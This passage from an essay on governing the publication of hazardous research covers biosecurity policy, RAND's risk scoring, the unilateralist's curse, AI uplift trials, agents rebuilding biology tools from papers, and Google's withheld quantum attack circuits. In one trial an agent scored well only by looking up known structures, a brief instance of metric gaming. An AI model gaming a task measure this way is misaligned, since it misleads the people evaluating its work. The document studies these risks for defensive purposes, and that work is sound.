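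On AI, the policy allows purely computational research, even if it produces designs for new agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person on a list of concern. It does cover any proposal to make a dangerous agent designed on a computer. The White House will convene a group to monitor work that combines AI and biology, and Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that the administration chose to monitor this work rather than ban funding for it. The imaginary team never touches a virus, so the ban would not cover its project, although its retrained model could help someone who works with one.

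NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to researchers dated 28 July, gave agencies 90 days to set up the review body and 120 days to publish guidance. Projects that the NIH had already flagged were to stay on hold until both were in place. Infectious disease experts objected that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026). Supporters of the H5N1 papers had made much the same argument in 2012 against withholding results that already existed. A funding ban means losing whatever the experiment would have taught, so a mistaken ban can do more harm than a mistaken redaction.

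### Scoring a project with RAND's framework

RAND's framework covers some of the work that federal policy leaves out. Atanda and colleagues wrote it for RAND's biosecurity centre, whose interests include AI in biology. The framework deals only with information, so a laboratory would need further rules for its viruses and equipment.

Researchers fill in the first form while drafting a proposal. It has ten questions and usually takes less than half an hour. They start by stating whether the project is likely to discover, create or worsen an information hazard. If not, they can skip the other questions about the hazard. Otherwise they describe who might exploit the information, how bad the harm could be, how they would reduce it, and what benefits would be lost by keeping the information secret. The centre's leaders can stop the project at this point. If it goes ahead, the team fills in a second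 form, with 16 more detailed questions, within eight weeks of starting and no later than the project's midpoint. Before publishing, the team goes through both forms again to catch unexpected hazards.

The scores come from the second form. For four questions about likelihood, researchers choose a number from 1 (almost no chance) to 5 (almost certain), on a scale adapted from one used by US intelligence agencies. Four more questions, on matters such as detecting misuse early and tracing who did it, feed into a consequence score from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The team averages each set, converts the averages into what the framework calls anchored scores, and looks up the pair in a five-by-five grid. Each square of the grid belongs to one of four risk groups:

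- **Low:** the research goes ahead with no restrictions.
- **Intermediate:** the research goes ahead, but the team publishes without the hazardous parts, such as methods or sensitive data.
- **High:** the research goes ahead, but the team shares the results only with selected people who need them.
- **Critical:** the team does not do the research.

In the framework's example, a study that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequence falls in the intermediate group. A moderate chance of fairly limited harm is therefore enough to keep the methods out of the paper. Some teams would find this cautious default hard to accept.

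The grid works worst for rare catastrophes, which are the main reason to have it. Atanda and colleagues warn that a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance can get the same likelihood score. If the worst case were a million deaths, the first would mean 100 expected deaths and the second 10,000. They advise calculating expected harm directly for these cases. The scores are also no more accurate than the guesses behind them, and researchers may answer "I don't know" to the questions about consequences.

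For the high-risk group, the framework assumes that a team can share its work with selected readers without a leak. The US government could not arrange that for the H5N1 papers in 2012. One expert who advised RAND cautioned that information is very hard to control once the government has it, even on a need-to-know basis. The centre's leaders also make the final decision about their own centre's research, and any outside experts they consult only advise.

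### The unilateralist's curse

A careful review at one institution achieves little if another team publishes the same result. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analyse this problem in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. The curse arises when any member of a group can act alone in a way that affects everyone. Even if they all want what is best for everyone, someone will act too often, because it takes only the member who is most optimistic about the outcome to go ahead.

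Suppose N teams hold the same finding, which would do more harm than good if published. Each team judges independently and has probability q of wrongly deciding that publication is safe. All of them hold back with probability (1 − q)^N, so the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − q)^N. Even if q is only 5%, that chance is 40% with 10 teams and 64% with 20.

In the paper's model, q depends on how harmful publication really is. Each team's estimate of the net benefit is the true value plus a random error. If the true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero, a single team gets the sign wrong about 16% of the time, and the chance that at least one of four teams releases the finding by mistake is about 50%. Real teams read the same literature and tend to make the same mistakes, so the actual risk is lower than the formula gives. But N should count everyone who could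 release the finding on their own, which may be dozens of people on a large project.

Researchers who decide to keep a finding secret may also change their minds later. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction. He decided to tell no one, and guessed correctly that others were doing similar experiments. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which started Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

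One remedy is for the teams to share what they know before any of them acts. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg point out that the teams may not know of each other, that discussion takes time, and that the teams may still disagree afterward. Sharing the evidence can also amount to the disclosure they are deciding whether to make.

A team that cannot talk to the others can require a higher estimated benefit before it publishes. It should ask whether it would still publish if it knew that every other team had examined the same finding and held back, because its choice makes a difference only in that case. In the paper's worked example, a team that is the only one with the finding should publish if it estimates a net benefit above zero. With two teams, each should require an estimate of 0.54 standard deviations of the estimation error, and with four, each should require 1. These thresholds depend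 on the number of teams and on how good or bad such findings usually are, and a real team would have to guess both.

The teams can also agree to follow an existing law, a custom or a majority vote, whatever they privately think. In simulations with five teams, voting did almost as well as knowing the true value. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards publishing, but teams are unlikely to adopt such an arbitrary rule. Molecular biologists similarly deferred to a group decision in 1974, when they paused some genetic engineering experiments until a conference the following year could agree on guidelines. But national laws apply only within each country, so the most permissive country can determine whether the work is published, just as the most optimistic team would without an agreement. A vote among those able to publish also excludes people who would bear the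 harm and scientists who thought the work too dangerous to start.

The same arithmetic applies when many people hold a veto. If five reviewers can each block a paper, and each independently objects to a safe one 10% of the time, they will block 41% of safe papers. One body that decides by majority is therefore better than a long chain of people who must all approve.

A more basic objection is that progress has often depended on people who defied their peers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most others with access would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg reply that people may remember the mavericks who turned out to be right better than those who did damage. A wider vote that included the public might also have backed Ellsberg. They add that scholars in earlier centuries were probably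 too deferential, so a push to act alone may have helped them. Scientists today don't need that push because they already win prizes for being first.

### Author, institution, journal or government

Authors know the work best and see the hazard first, but they also gain most from publishing, and few know much about who might misuse their results. In a paper for the National Academies, Duane Lindner and Winalee Carter of Sandia National Laboratories observed that enthusiasm can lead researchers to overestimate the benefits, while ignorance of real threats makes the risks easy to discount. Tim Stearns, a Stanford biologist, wrote that few of his colleagues were familiar with the biosecurity board's work.

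A university or company can require a review before it commits staff and money, and can keep the details confidential. But it shares its researchers' interest in grants and prestige. Junior safety staff may also have to overrule a prominent professor, and Gillum and colleagues cite research showing that high-status lab heads often resist safety requirements.

Journals have the least power to keep a finding from being published, since an author they reject can go elsewhere. *Nature* decided in 2012 that, as a general policy, it would not redact key findings or send them only to selected readers, which leaves its editors to either publish a paper in full or reject it. Imperiale told the National Academies that editors and reviewers lack the training to recognise dual-use research of concern, and that asking them to screen for it is unfair.

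Governments have intelligence about threats and can set one rule for many teams, but a worried researcher may struggle to find the right official. At a National Academies meeting, Carrie Wolinetz of the NIH said that if a scientist with an alarming manuscript searched for the policy online and emailed her office, the manuscript might go to internal committees and then perhaps to the biosecurity board, though that would depend very much on the manuscript. She thought such cases too rare to justify a formal process. The board reviewed only six manuscripts between 2004 and 2017, and according to an analysis cited by Atanda and colleagues, it has not given this kind of help since the H5N1 dispute.

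Imperiale and Relman proposed a standing group of scientists, security experts and members of the public, which scientific academies might run internationally. It would cover both private and public research. Of the options here, this comes closest to solving the unilateralist's curse, because one group could decide for teams in several countries. However, it could not compel a team that ignored it, and nobody could expect it to read every proposal. It makes sense for authors to flag hazards, for their institutions to review them early, and for an outside group to settle the few hard cases.

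### What the US government can forbid

US policy starts from National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued in 1985. It bars restrictions on publishing federally funded research unless the government has classified the work or a statute provides otherwise. Officials who want to keep a result secret are therefore supposed to classify the research, ideally before it begins.

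American export rules, like the Dutch ones, are a poor substitute for classification. Lawyers told the National Academies that the Commerce Department's rules stop applying to a result once a researcher puts it online without restrictions, however dangerous it is. Stricter enforcement might even lead researchers to skip a security review and publish sooner. The State Department's rules on weapons are tougher. In 2016 a federal appeals court sided two to one with the department, which had stopped an American from posting design files for a 3D-printed gun. The dissenting judge argued that the department had violated the constitutional right to free speech.

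The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret if disclosure would harm national security, even if the work was privately funded. Each order lasts up to a year, and officials can renew it. But the Act works through the patent system, so it does little to stop researchers who publish without applying for a patent.

The broadest power concerns nuclear weapons. Smith and Sandbrink note that since the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, all information about them has counted as "restricted data" until the government declassifies it. This can include facts that a private citizen works out alone. The government tested the law in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had no access to classified documents and had pieced the design together from public sources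 and interviews. According to Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, the staff believed that secrecy let a small elite set nuclear policy without proper scrutiny, and that this harm outweighed the risk of helping more countries build the bomb.

A federal judge in Wisconsin barred a magazine from publishing the article while the case went on, which American courts almost never do. The order held for about six months, but it covered only the magazine, and other people had worked out the same information. A newspaper then printed a letter containing much of it, the government dropped the case, and the magazine ran the article. No higher court decided whether the order was constitutional.

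The United States has no comparable statute for biology or AI. If the imaginary team works there without federal money and does not seek a patent, probably no law would stop it from submitting on Friday. Review therefore depends mostly on what researchers, funders and employers agree among themselves.

### When "hazard" is an excuse

Anyone who can withhold results for safety can also withhold them for other reasons. Smith and Sandbrink warn that researchers with badly documented or invented data might claim a security concern to avoid sharing it. An AI company might do the same with a result that would help its competitors or embarrass it. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether safety is the real reason, because they are not allowed to see the evidence that would settle it.

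Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a procedure to make such claims checkable. A committee decides on each restriction. It includes the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and at least one outside expert in the field. The members sign a form that sets out who could misuse the material and how, the likelihood and severity of the harm, and whether redaction or limited access would reduce it. The form also states how much the team will release and when the committee will review the restriction. Any omission is by itself a reason to refuse the restriction.

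The committee then records in a public log the kinds of material withheld, the level of restriction, the date or condition for the next review and the names of the members who signed. Anyone can challenge the restriction or the choice of members, or object if the restriction outlasts its review date. A challenge goes to a new committee, and at least half of its members must have had no part in the original decision.

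This would make a false claim of hazard riskier, since named people would have to sign a specific account of the danger. It would also stop a temporary restriction from becoming permanent unnoticed. But the lead researcher sits on the committee, and for some claims a company may use its own safety team instead of the outside expert. Navaie's scheme also accepts commercial confidentiality as a reason to withhold material. The log would work better if each entry had to record whether material was withheld for safety or business reasons.

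The log could itself create an attention hazard. If an entry records that a named laboratory has withheld a method for defeating a particular safeguard, readers learn that the method exists. For the most sensitive findings, the committee could use broad categories or delay the entry, though this would make outside scrutiny somewhat harder.

Navaie has tried out the scoring system for research practices on eight published papers, but that trial did not cover the committee procedure. A laboratory that adopted the full set of rules alone would take on burdens that its competitors avoid, so Navaie proposes that conferences, funders and regulators require the rules of everyone. Conferences are well placed to start because they could ask about hazards when authors register a paper and keep flagged submissions offline until someone has reviewed them.

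## Judging what publication adds for attackers and for defenders

A risk score such as RAND's depends partly on how bad the worst outcome would be, which depends on the subject and stays the same whether or not the team publishes. To judge a particular paper, a reviewer has to compare what attackers and defenders could do with and without it.

### The offense-defense balance

Shevlane and Dafoe (2019), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, describe what determines how much publication helps attackers and defenders. The first factor is whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway. A criminal group that already uses a method gains nothing from reading about it, and one that would have worked it out next month gains a month. Attackers must also be able to use what they read. Those who gain most are therefore in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the result but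 not to have found it themselves. To benefit, defenders have to notice the paper, understand it and put people to work on the problem. A fix must also exist and reach everyone at risk.

A simple model, which is not in their paper, shows how these factors combine. Let H be the harm that would follow if every attacker able to use a finding had it and nobody had prepared. Let p be the share of that harm that would happen without publication, because some attackers would get the finding anyway. Let d be the share that defenders could prevent after reading the paper. If the paper stays unpublished, the expected harm is pH. If it comes out, the expected harm is (1 − d)H. Publication therefore changes the harm by

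(1 − p − d)H

and makes people safer only if p and d add up to more than 1. A more frightening subject has a larger H, which raises the stakes without changing whether publication helps or hurts. The model assumes that defenders learn nothing until the paper appears, so a private warning would change the comparison.

Suppose someone finds a flaw in popular web-server software that lets a stranger take over the machine running it. The table compares this flaw with Fouchier's H5N1 paper as it stood in 2012.

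| Question | Web-server flaw | Fouchier's H5N1 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get the knowledge anyway? | Quite possibly, because they search the same software for flaws | Less likely, because few laboratories did such work, though the techniques were widely known |
| Can attackers use it? | Many can, with an ordinary computer | Few can, because it takes a laboratory and trained staff |
| Can defenders absorb it? | Yes, the software's own programmers can | Partly, because flu laboratories still have to test live viruses |
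| Does a fix exist? | Usually, in the form of a small change to the code | Only in part, because vaccines and drugs may not work well enough |
| Can defenders deploy it? | Yes, through an online update, though some users are slow to install it | Slowly, because someone has to make the doses and give them to whole populations |

Some invented numbers illustrate how much the two cases differ. For the software flaw, suppose that 90% of defenders absorb the paper, the chance of a fix is 90%, and the fix reaches 90% of the machines. Multiplying these gives a d of about 0.73. If p is 0.5, publication lowers the expected harm by 23% of H. For the virus, suppose that 90% of defenders absorb the paper, but the chance of an adequate vaccine or drug is 40% and it reaches only 30% of people in time. Then d is about 0.11, and if p is 0.2, publication raises the expected harm by 69% of H. The same rule,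 to publish if doing so reduces expected harm, therefore favours publishing the flaw and withholding the virus paper.

Publishing the software flaw would do slightly more harm than good, even with the same fix, if attackers had only a 10% chance of finding it themselves. A flaw in medical devices that nobody can update is closer to the virus. So is the imaginary team's retraining method, because a developer cannot patch copies of a model that people have already downloaded. AI researchers had taken many of their ideas about publication from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe warn them not to assume that publishing their own work favours defenders, even though disclosing software flaws often does.

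With these numbers, publishing Fouchier's paper increased the expected harm. Publication could still have been right if H was small enough for the scientific benefits to outweigh the increase. H is small if hardly any hostile readers can carry out the method, which is a common reason people think such papers are safe to publish. The board's dispute over "immediately enabling" data was mainly about what the published genetic changes would produce and did not settle how many people could do the work.

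### Why written methods were not enough for past weapons programmes

Tacit knowledge is hard to write down because people often don't know they have it. In a Hear This Idea podcast interview, *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, the biodefence scholar gives the example of biologists who say their cells look happy but can't easily tell a beginner what to look for. Microbes also react to conditions that are hard to measure or control, such as the room's humidity and air movement. Skill with one microbe carries over poorly to another, so a group that switches microbes after a failure largely starts again.

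Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and a colleague interviewed people who had worked in the American and Soviet weapons programmes, including technicians and managers. In the 1970s the Soviet Union staffed a new laboratory called Vector with leading virologists from Novosibirsk. Even with training from weapons scientists at another site, the virologists needed about five years to learn weapons work. American veterans, who had started without such teachers, told her that it had taken them about two decades. In *Barriers to bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) concludes that gathering the necessary information and expertise did not guarantee success.

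Vogel came to a similar view in *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a study of a former Soviet production plant in Kazakhstan. She found that money, recipes, equipment and infrastructure were not enough to make a militarily useful weapon. The remaining know-how lay in the experience of the people who had done the work.

Experts can easily overlook how much skill their work requires. Soon after the anthrax letters of 2001, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked a Russian veteran whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon, and he said of course they could. She then asked him to describe each stage. At every stage he thought of something else they would have to know, and he finally admitted that it was not that simple. American veterans changed their minds in the same way. Authors estimating what their paper adds could try the same exercise, since their first guess is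 likely to leave out skills they no longer notice using.

The best-known terrorist case is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin in 1995. It also tried to make biological weapons but failed. Danzig, Sageman and Leighton (2011) examined both efforts in *Aum Shinrikyo*. At the report's launch, Danzig said that trained chemists can follow a recipe, but that growing bacteria takes a hands-on feel, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). This explanation is plausible but incomplete. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* also emphasises how hard it is to obtain virulent strains and to spread an agent widely, problems that better laboratory technique alone would not have solved.

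The contrast between biology and chemistry may also be overstated. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, a study of how people discuss such risks, notes that other scholars find tacit knowledge in every science, and that one found it even in using a bread machine that comes with instructions.

One research group assembled poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and its experience is a closer test of how much a published method helps readers. *Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion* cites interviews with the group indicating that the experiment is slow and difficult to repeat, even for virologists who know the system. This suggests that a paper alone would not have been enough for a beginner.

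But this evidence comes from a handful of cases. The Soviet and American programmes were building weapons for armies, so their timetables may greatly overstate what a smaller project would need. Scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, argue that specialists now rely too much on inexperience as a barrier. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) divides tacit knowledge by how long it takes to acquire. It estimates that beginners can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, that learning to follow a whole protocol reliably takes weeks to months, and that learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years.

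They contend that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. As part of their evidence, they cite the number of people with such skills, including the 7,500 students who enter an international bioengineering competition each year. But most of those students presumably had teachers and working laboratories, and an attacker might have neither. Still, the time estimates are useful for judging a paper. If the difficult step in a method is handling a pipette, it will delay a determined reader by a few weeks, but most readers will never get past a step that requires diagnosing failures nobody has seen before.

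### What AI assistance has added so far

Unlike a paper, an AI model can answer a beginner's questions at every step. Two studies published in February 2026 used models from around mid-2025 to measure "uplift", meaning how much better people do with AI than with the internet alone.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of problems, all done on a computer. Ten participants without a science background answered written questions for two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and some programming experience, were split between an AI group and an internet group. They worked on longer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the most involved.

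Average accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but the confidence interval they give (2.63 to 6.87) is for an odds ratio, and accuracy itself was roughly three and a half times as high with AI. On a test of practical virology problems, novices with AI scored 28%, novices without it 5%, and experts without it 22%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this does not show that novices had become as capable as virologists. Nearly 90% of those using AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards.

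AI made no measurable difference on one long virology task, where novices scored 53% with it and 58% without. Everyone had the key published paper for that task, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the advantage. If they are right, much of the help from AI came from finding the relevant science, and it adds less for someone who already has the right paper. The result is weak evidence, because the organisers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

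Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the question in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work through five tasks. Together the tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus common in gene therapy. Staff gave participants safety training and told them the goals, but not how to reach them.

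AI had no statistically significant effect on the main outcome. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing human cells, with 69% succeeding against 55%, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. AI users also got further through the procedures and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect and even a lower chance of success.

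The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Its planners had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, and far fewer did. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

More than half of the beginners in the internet group grew human cells successfully without AI or a teacher, although laboratories usually teach this skill in person. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Some tacit knowledge may be easier to show than to describe, and video already lets people show it.

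The null result might mean that beginners lacked the manual skill for the work, or that the AI gave them bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one task, assembling pieces of DNA. The original analysis had counted 56 AI users as choosing the right materials, and only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that manual skill was the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several possible materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method, and 41% of those 29 succeeded.

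Participants who chose correctly may have been more able in other ways, so 41% may be too high for beginners overall. It still suggests that a good part of the barrier was wrong information, which better models can fix. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found and handle badly worded questions better, so they expect a new trial might find more uplift. Until someone runs one, the 2025 result is a poor guide to what a beginner can do with the models available at the end of 2026.

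### Hazards that grow after publication

Readers of a published method get better tools over time, so a team may be right that hardly anyone can use its paper today and still be wrong about the paper's effect over twenty years. Automated laboratories could reduce the manual skill needed to carry out a method. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments on DNA, so the person who makes a request no longer has to supply all the skill. People still built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals and dealt with some equipment failures, and the work does not show that a novice could use it to do something dangerous.

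For computational work, the change has already happened. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild specialised biology tools from their written descriptions. Each agent received the training data and either the full paper or only the abstract. It had 12 hours on one graphics processor, without internet access, to train a working tool, which the researchers compared with the original on a single measure.

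One of the tools was a commercial program for designing molecules. Its developers had published a paper but kept the code and the trained model private. All four agents roughly matched its score, even when they had only the abstract, and an attempt cost about $13 on average. Claude Opus 5 also matched a well-known protein design tool from its abstract alone, and did better with the full paper. No agent clearly rebuilt the most complex tool. GPT-5.6 Sol scored well on it only by looking up known protein structures instead of generating new ones.

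These results don't show that the copies were as good as the originals overall. The agents aimed at one measure, and on the commercial tool there was little room to do better or worse. The agents may also have remembered published code for the two open-source tools. The researchers gave them the training data, which a cautious developer could withhold. Even so, developers who released a method but withheld the tool itself may have given away more than they intended. The UK's AI Security Institute, which ran the study with SecureBio, warns in *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) that such rebuilding may undermine safeguards against misuse.

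A team with a computational result could run a similar test before release by giving its manuscript to the best available agent on an isolated computer and seeing how far the agent got. The test could create the artefact the team is worried about, so the team would need to secure the computer and delete the output. If the agent succeeded, the team would have a strong reason to treat the method and the artefact as equally hazardous. A failure would be less informative, because next year's agents will be able to read the same paper and might succeed.

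Better tools help defenders too. An agent that can exploit a software flaw may also be able to write the patch, so d can rise along with the number of capable attackers. AI might also speed up the design of a vaccine, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to everyone at risk. Where the slow part of the defence is physical, attackers may gain more than defenders from the same progress.

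A small yearly risk can add up quickly if it grows. Suppose a paper creates a 0.01% chance of catastrophic misuse in each of its first two years. If that yearly chance stayed the same, the total over 20 years would be about 0.2%. If it doubled every two years as readers' tools improved, the total would be about 19%, mostly from the last four years. Nobody knows the real growth rate for any paper, and it could differ greatly between fields. But a reviewer who considers only today's readers in effect assumes zero growth, and the team cannot withdraw the paper if that assumption turns out to be wrong.

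Someone else might have released the same method anyway, so the decision to publish now may account for only part of this risk. If another team would have published it two years later, the decision adds only the risk from those two years, about 0.02%. If the method would otherwise have stayed secret for 20 years, the decision adds the whole 19%.

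## Estimating how long a withheld finding stays secret

How much misuse a team prevents by withholding a paper depends on how long the method stays secret. In 2026 a quantum computing team at Google announced a result but withheld the method, which stayed secret for about two months.

### Google's withheld quantum circuits

Elliptic-curve cryptography secures Bitcoin, Ethereum and much of the web's traffic. It relies on the difficulty of working out a private key from the matching public key. An ordinary computer would take far too long, but a large enough quantum computer could do it with Shor's algorithm, known since 1994. No such machine exists yet. In *Why mathematicians are hiding research results in zero-knowledge proofs*, Bischoff puts the record in July 2026 at just under 100 logical qubits, the error-corrected units of a quantum computer's memory. Researchers measure the resources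 an attack needs in logical qubits and in Toffoli gates, the computationally demanding operations that largely determine how long it takes. When these requirements fall, a smaller machine is enough, and defenders have less time to switch to other cryptography.

Around the middle of 2025, Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google Quantum AI, found a way to cut the computing resources needed for the attack by a factor of about ten. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) recalls that he had published similar improvements before but met pushback this time. He thought it possible, though unlikely, that a quantum computer able to break codes would exist within years, and that in that case some companies would not replace their cryptography in time. The compromise was to publish the resources the attack needs but withhold the circuits, the sequences of operations that carry it out.

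*Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) announced the result on 31 March. The attack would need fewer than 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or fewer than 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. The best earlier design by gate count needed about 200 million gates and more than twice as many logical qubits. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a suitable quantum computer could break a Bitcoin key about nine minutes after receiving the public key.

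Google's team had earlier published its attacks on RSA, another widely used system, in full. Babbush and colleagues now thought that a detailed blueprint could help attackers. But they also thought silence was dangerous, because cryptocurrency users who overestimated how difficult an attack would be would put off a slow and difficult change. Publishing the figures without evidence could cause a panic, since a cryptocurrency's value depends on public confidence. With ordinary software, researchers usually withhold a flaw for a few months while the maker fixes it, and for longer if it is hard to fix. The team considered elliptic-curve cryptography hard to fix. It discussed the release with the US government and urged other researchers to follow its example.

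### What the zero-knowledge proof showed

Researchers had already tried zero-knowledge proofs on software flaws that were public. Google's team used one to announce a new attack. Its proof supports a narrow claim: the team has a circuit of a stated size that correctly performs "point addition", the main step of the attack, on most inputs. It works like this:

1. The team writes a public program that checks circuits, and feeds it the secret one.
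2. The program computes a hash of the circuit, a short fingerprint that commits the team to that circuit without revealing it.
3. It derives 9,024 test inputs from the circuit's own data, so the team cannot simply pick tests that the circuit will pass.
4. It runs the circuit on every test, stops if an answer is wrong, and counts the qubits and gates.
5. Software called a zero-knowledge virtual machine turns this run into a short proof that the program finished with the stated totals. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the circuit.

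A circuit that fails on a fraction ε of inputs passes every test with probability (1 − ε)^9024. That is about one in 2^131 for a 1% error rate and about one in 8,000 for a 0.1% error rate. At the lower rate, a cheat could make trivial changes to the circuit until it passed, but such small errors matter little because the attack needs correct results on most inputs, not all. Readers still have to work out the resources needed for the whole attack from those needed for one addition, but they can do that with published methods.

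Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* describes how Keegan Ryan of that security company forged a proof in April. Ryan claimed a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, which is impossible, yet the proof passed Google's original verification program. He exploited bugs in the program rather than breaking the cryptography. One bug let him run gates without the program counting them, and another let him erase qubits in a way that real quantum gates cannot. His circuit actually used about six million Toffoli gates. Babbush and colleagues fixed the program in a version dated 15 April, and the bugs did not affect their scientific result.

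With such a proof, readers have to trust a good deal of software instead of the team's word. Ryan says he found the bugs only because Google had released the checking program and documented it well. A team that hid both its circuit and its checking program would have been harder to catch.

### How an outsider matched the circuits

About two months after the announcement, André Schrottenloher, a researcher in Rennes, published circuits of nearly the same cost, along with the code. Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, gives these figures for one point addition, which the full attack performs 28 times:

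| Circuit | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Google, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |

Schrottenloher's circuits need about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and roughly a tenth fewer gates. He took the main idea from an earlier paper by Google's own team on a different quantum algorithm. That paper explained how to do multiplication, the part of point addition that uses the most resources, in less space. The proof itself revealed only two standard features of the design, but the team had already published the multiplication method. Gidney writes that the team knew anyone could apply the method to point addition, and that it had not expected the secret to last the year.

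Gidney thinks the secret would soon have come out even without that paper. Announcing a solution but refusing to share it attracts attention, and quantum computing is such a small field that publicity could easily multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. Knowing that a solution exists also makes it easier to find. Gidney's example is George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. After an announcement, anyone willing to use force also knows whom to threaten. Gidney concluded that the team should publish openly.

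The published totals were also a clue. Trail of Bits pointed out in April that designs based on one well-known method needed 512 extra qubits to keep a calculation reversible. If Google had started from that method, it must have found a way to avoid needing them, so rivals had a good idea of where to look.

One case is not enough to separate these causes. The announcement probably mattered, because nobody else published the method in the roughly ten months before it, and the method stayed secret for only two months afterwards. But the paper with the key idea had been out for only the last few of those ten months, and Schrottenloher might have made the connection without the announcement.

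Two months was also far less time than defenders needed. Google's target for moving to new cryptography is 2029, so the secret lasted for roughly a twentieth of the time until then. While it lasted, defenders had to plan around circuits they could not inspect. *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026) argues that Schrottenloher gave them the checkable circuits they had needed in March. Ivezic runs a consulting firm that sells advice on quantum risk, but the point about checking is sound.

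### Older secrets, from GCHQ to GPT-2

Some methods have stayed secret for years. At GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, James Ellis showed by early 1970 that two people could in principle communicate secretly without first sharing a key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology invented essentially the same method in 1977, and it became known as RSA. GCHQ did not reveal its earlier work until 1997, 24 years after Cocks found the method, but the method itself had stayed secret for only about four years.

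Differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, stayed secret longer. IBM researchers discovered it by 1974, while they were designing the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard. The US National Security Agency (NSA) already knew about the technique and asked them to keep it secret. IBM made the cipher resistant to the attack without explaining why it chose that design. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the technique in 1990, about 16 years later, and Don Coppersmith of IBM confirmed the earlier discovery in 1994. Anyone could study the finished cipher in the meantime, but few people outside governments worked on ciphers, and nobody had told them there was an attack to look for.

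Such stories are a biased sample because they include only secrets that eventually came out. A foreign agency that had found either method would presumably have kept it secret too.

Estimates are better for software flaws because there are thousands of them. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 flaws that a private group had kept secret, along with the code to exploit them. On average, a flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years after its discovery. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws.

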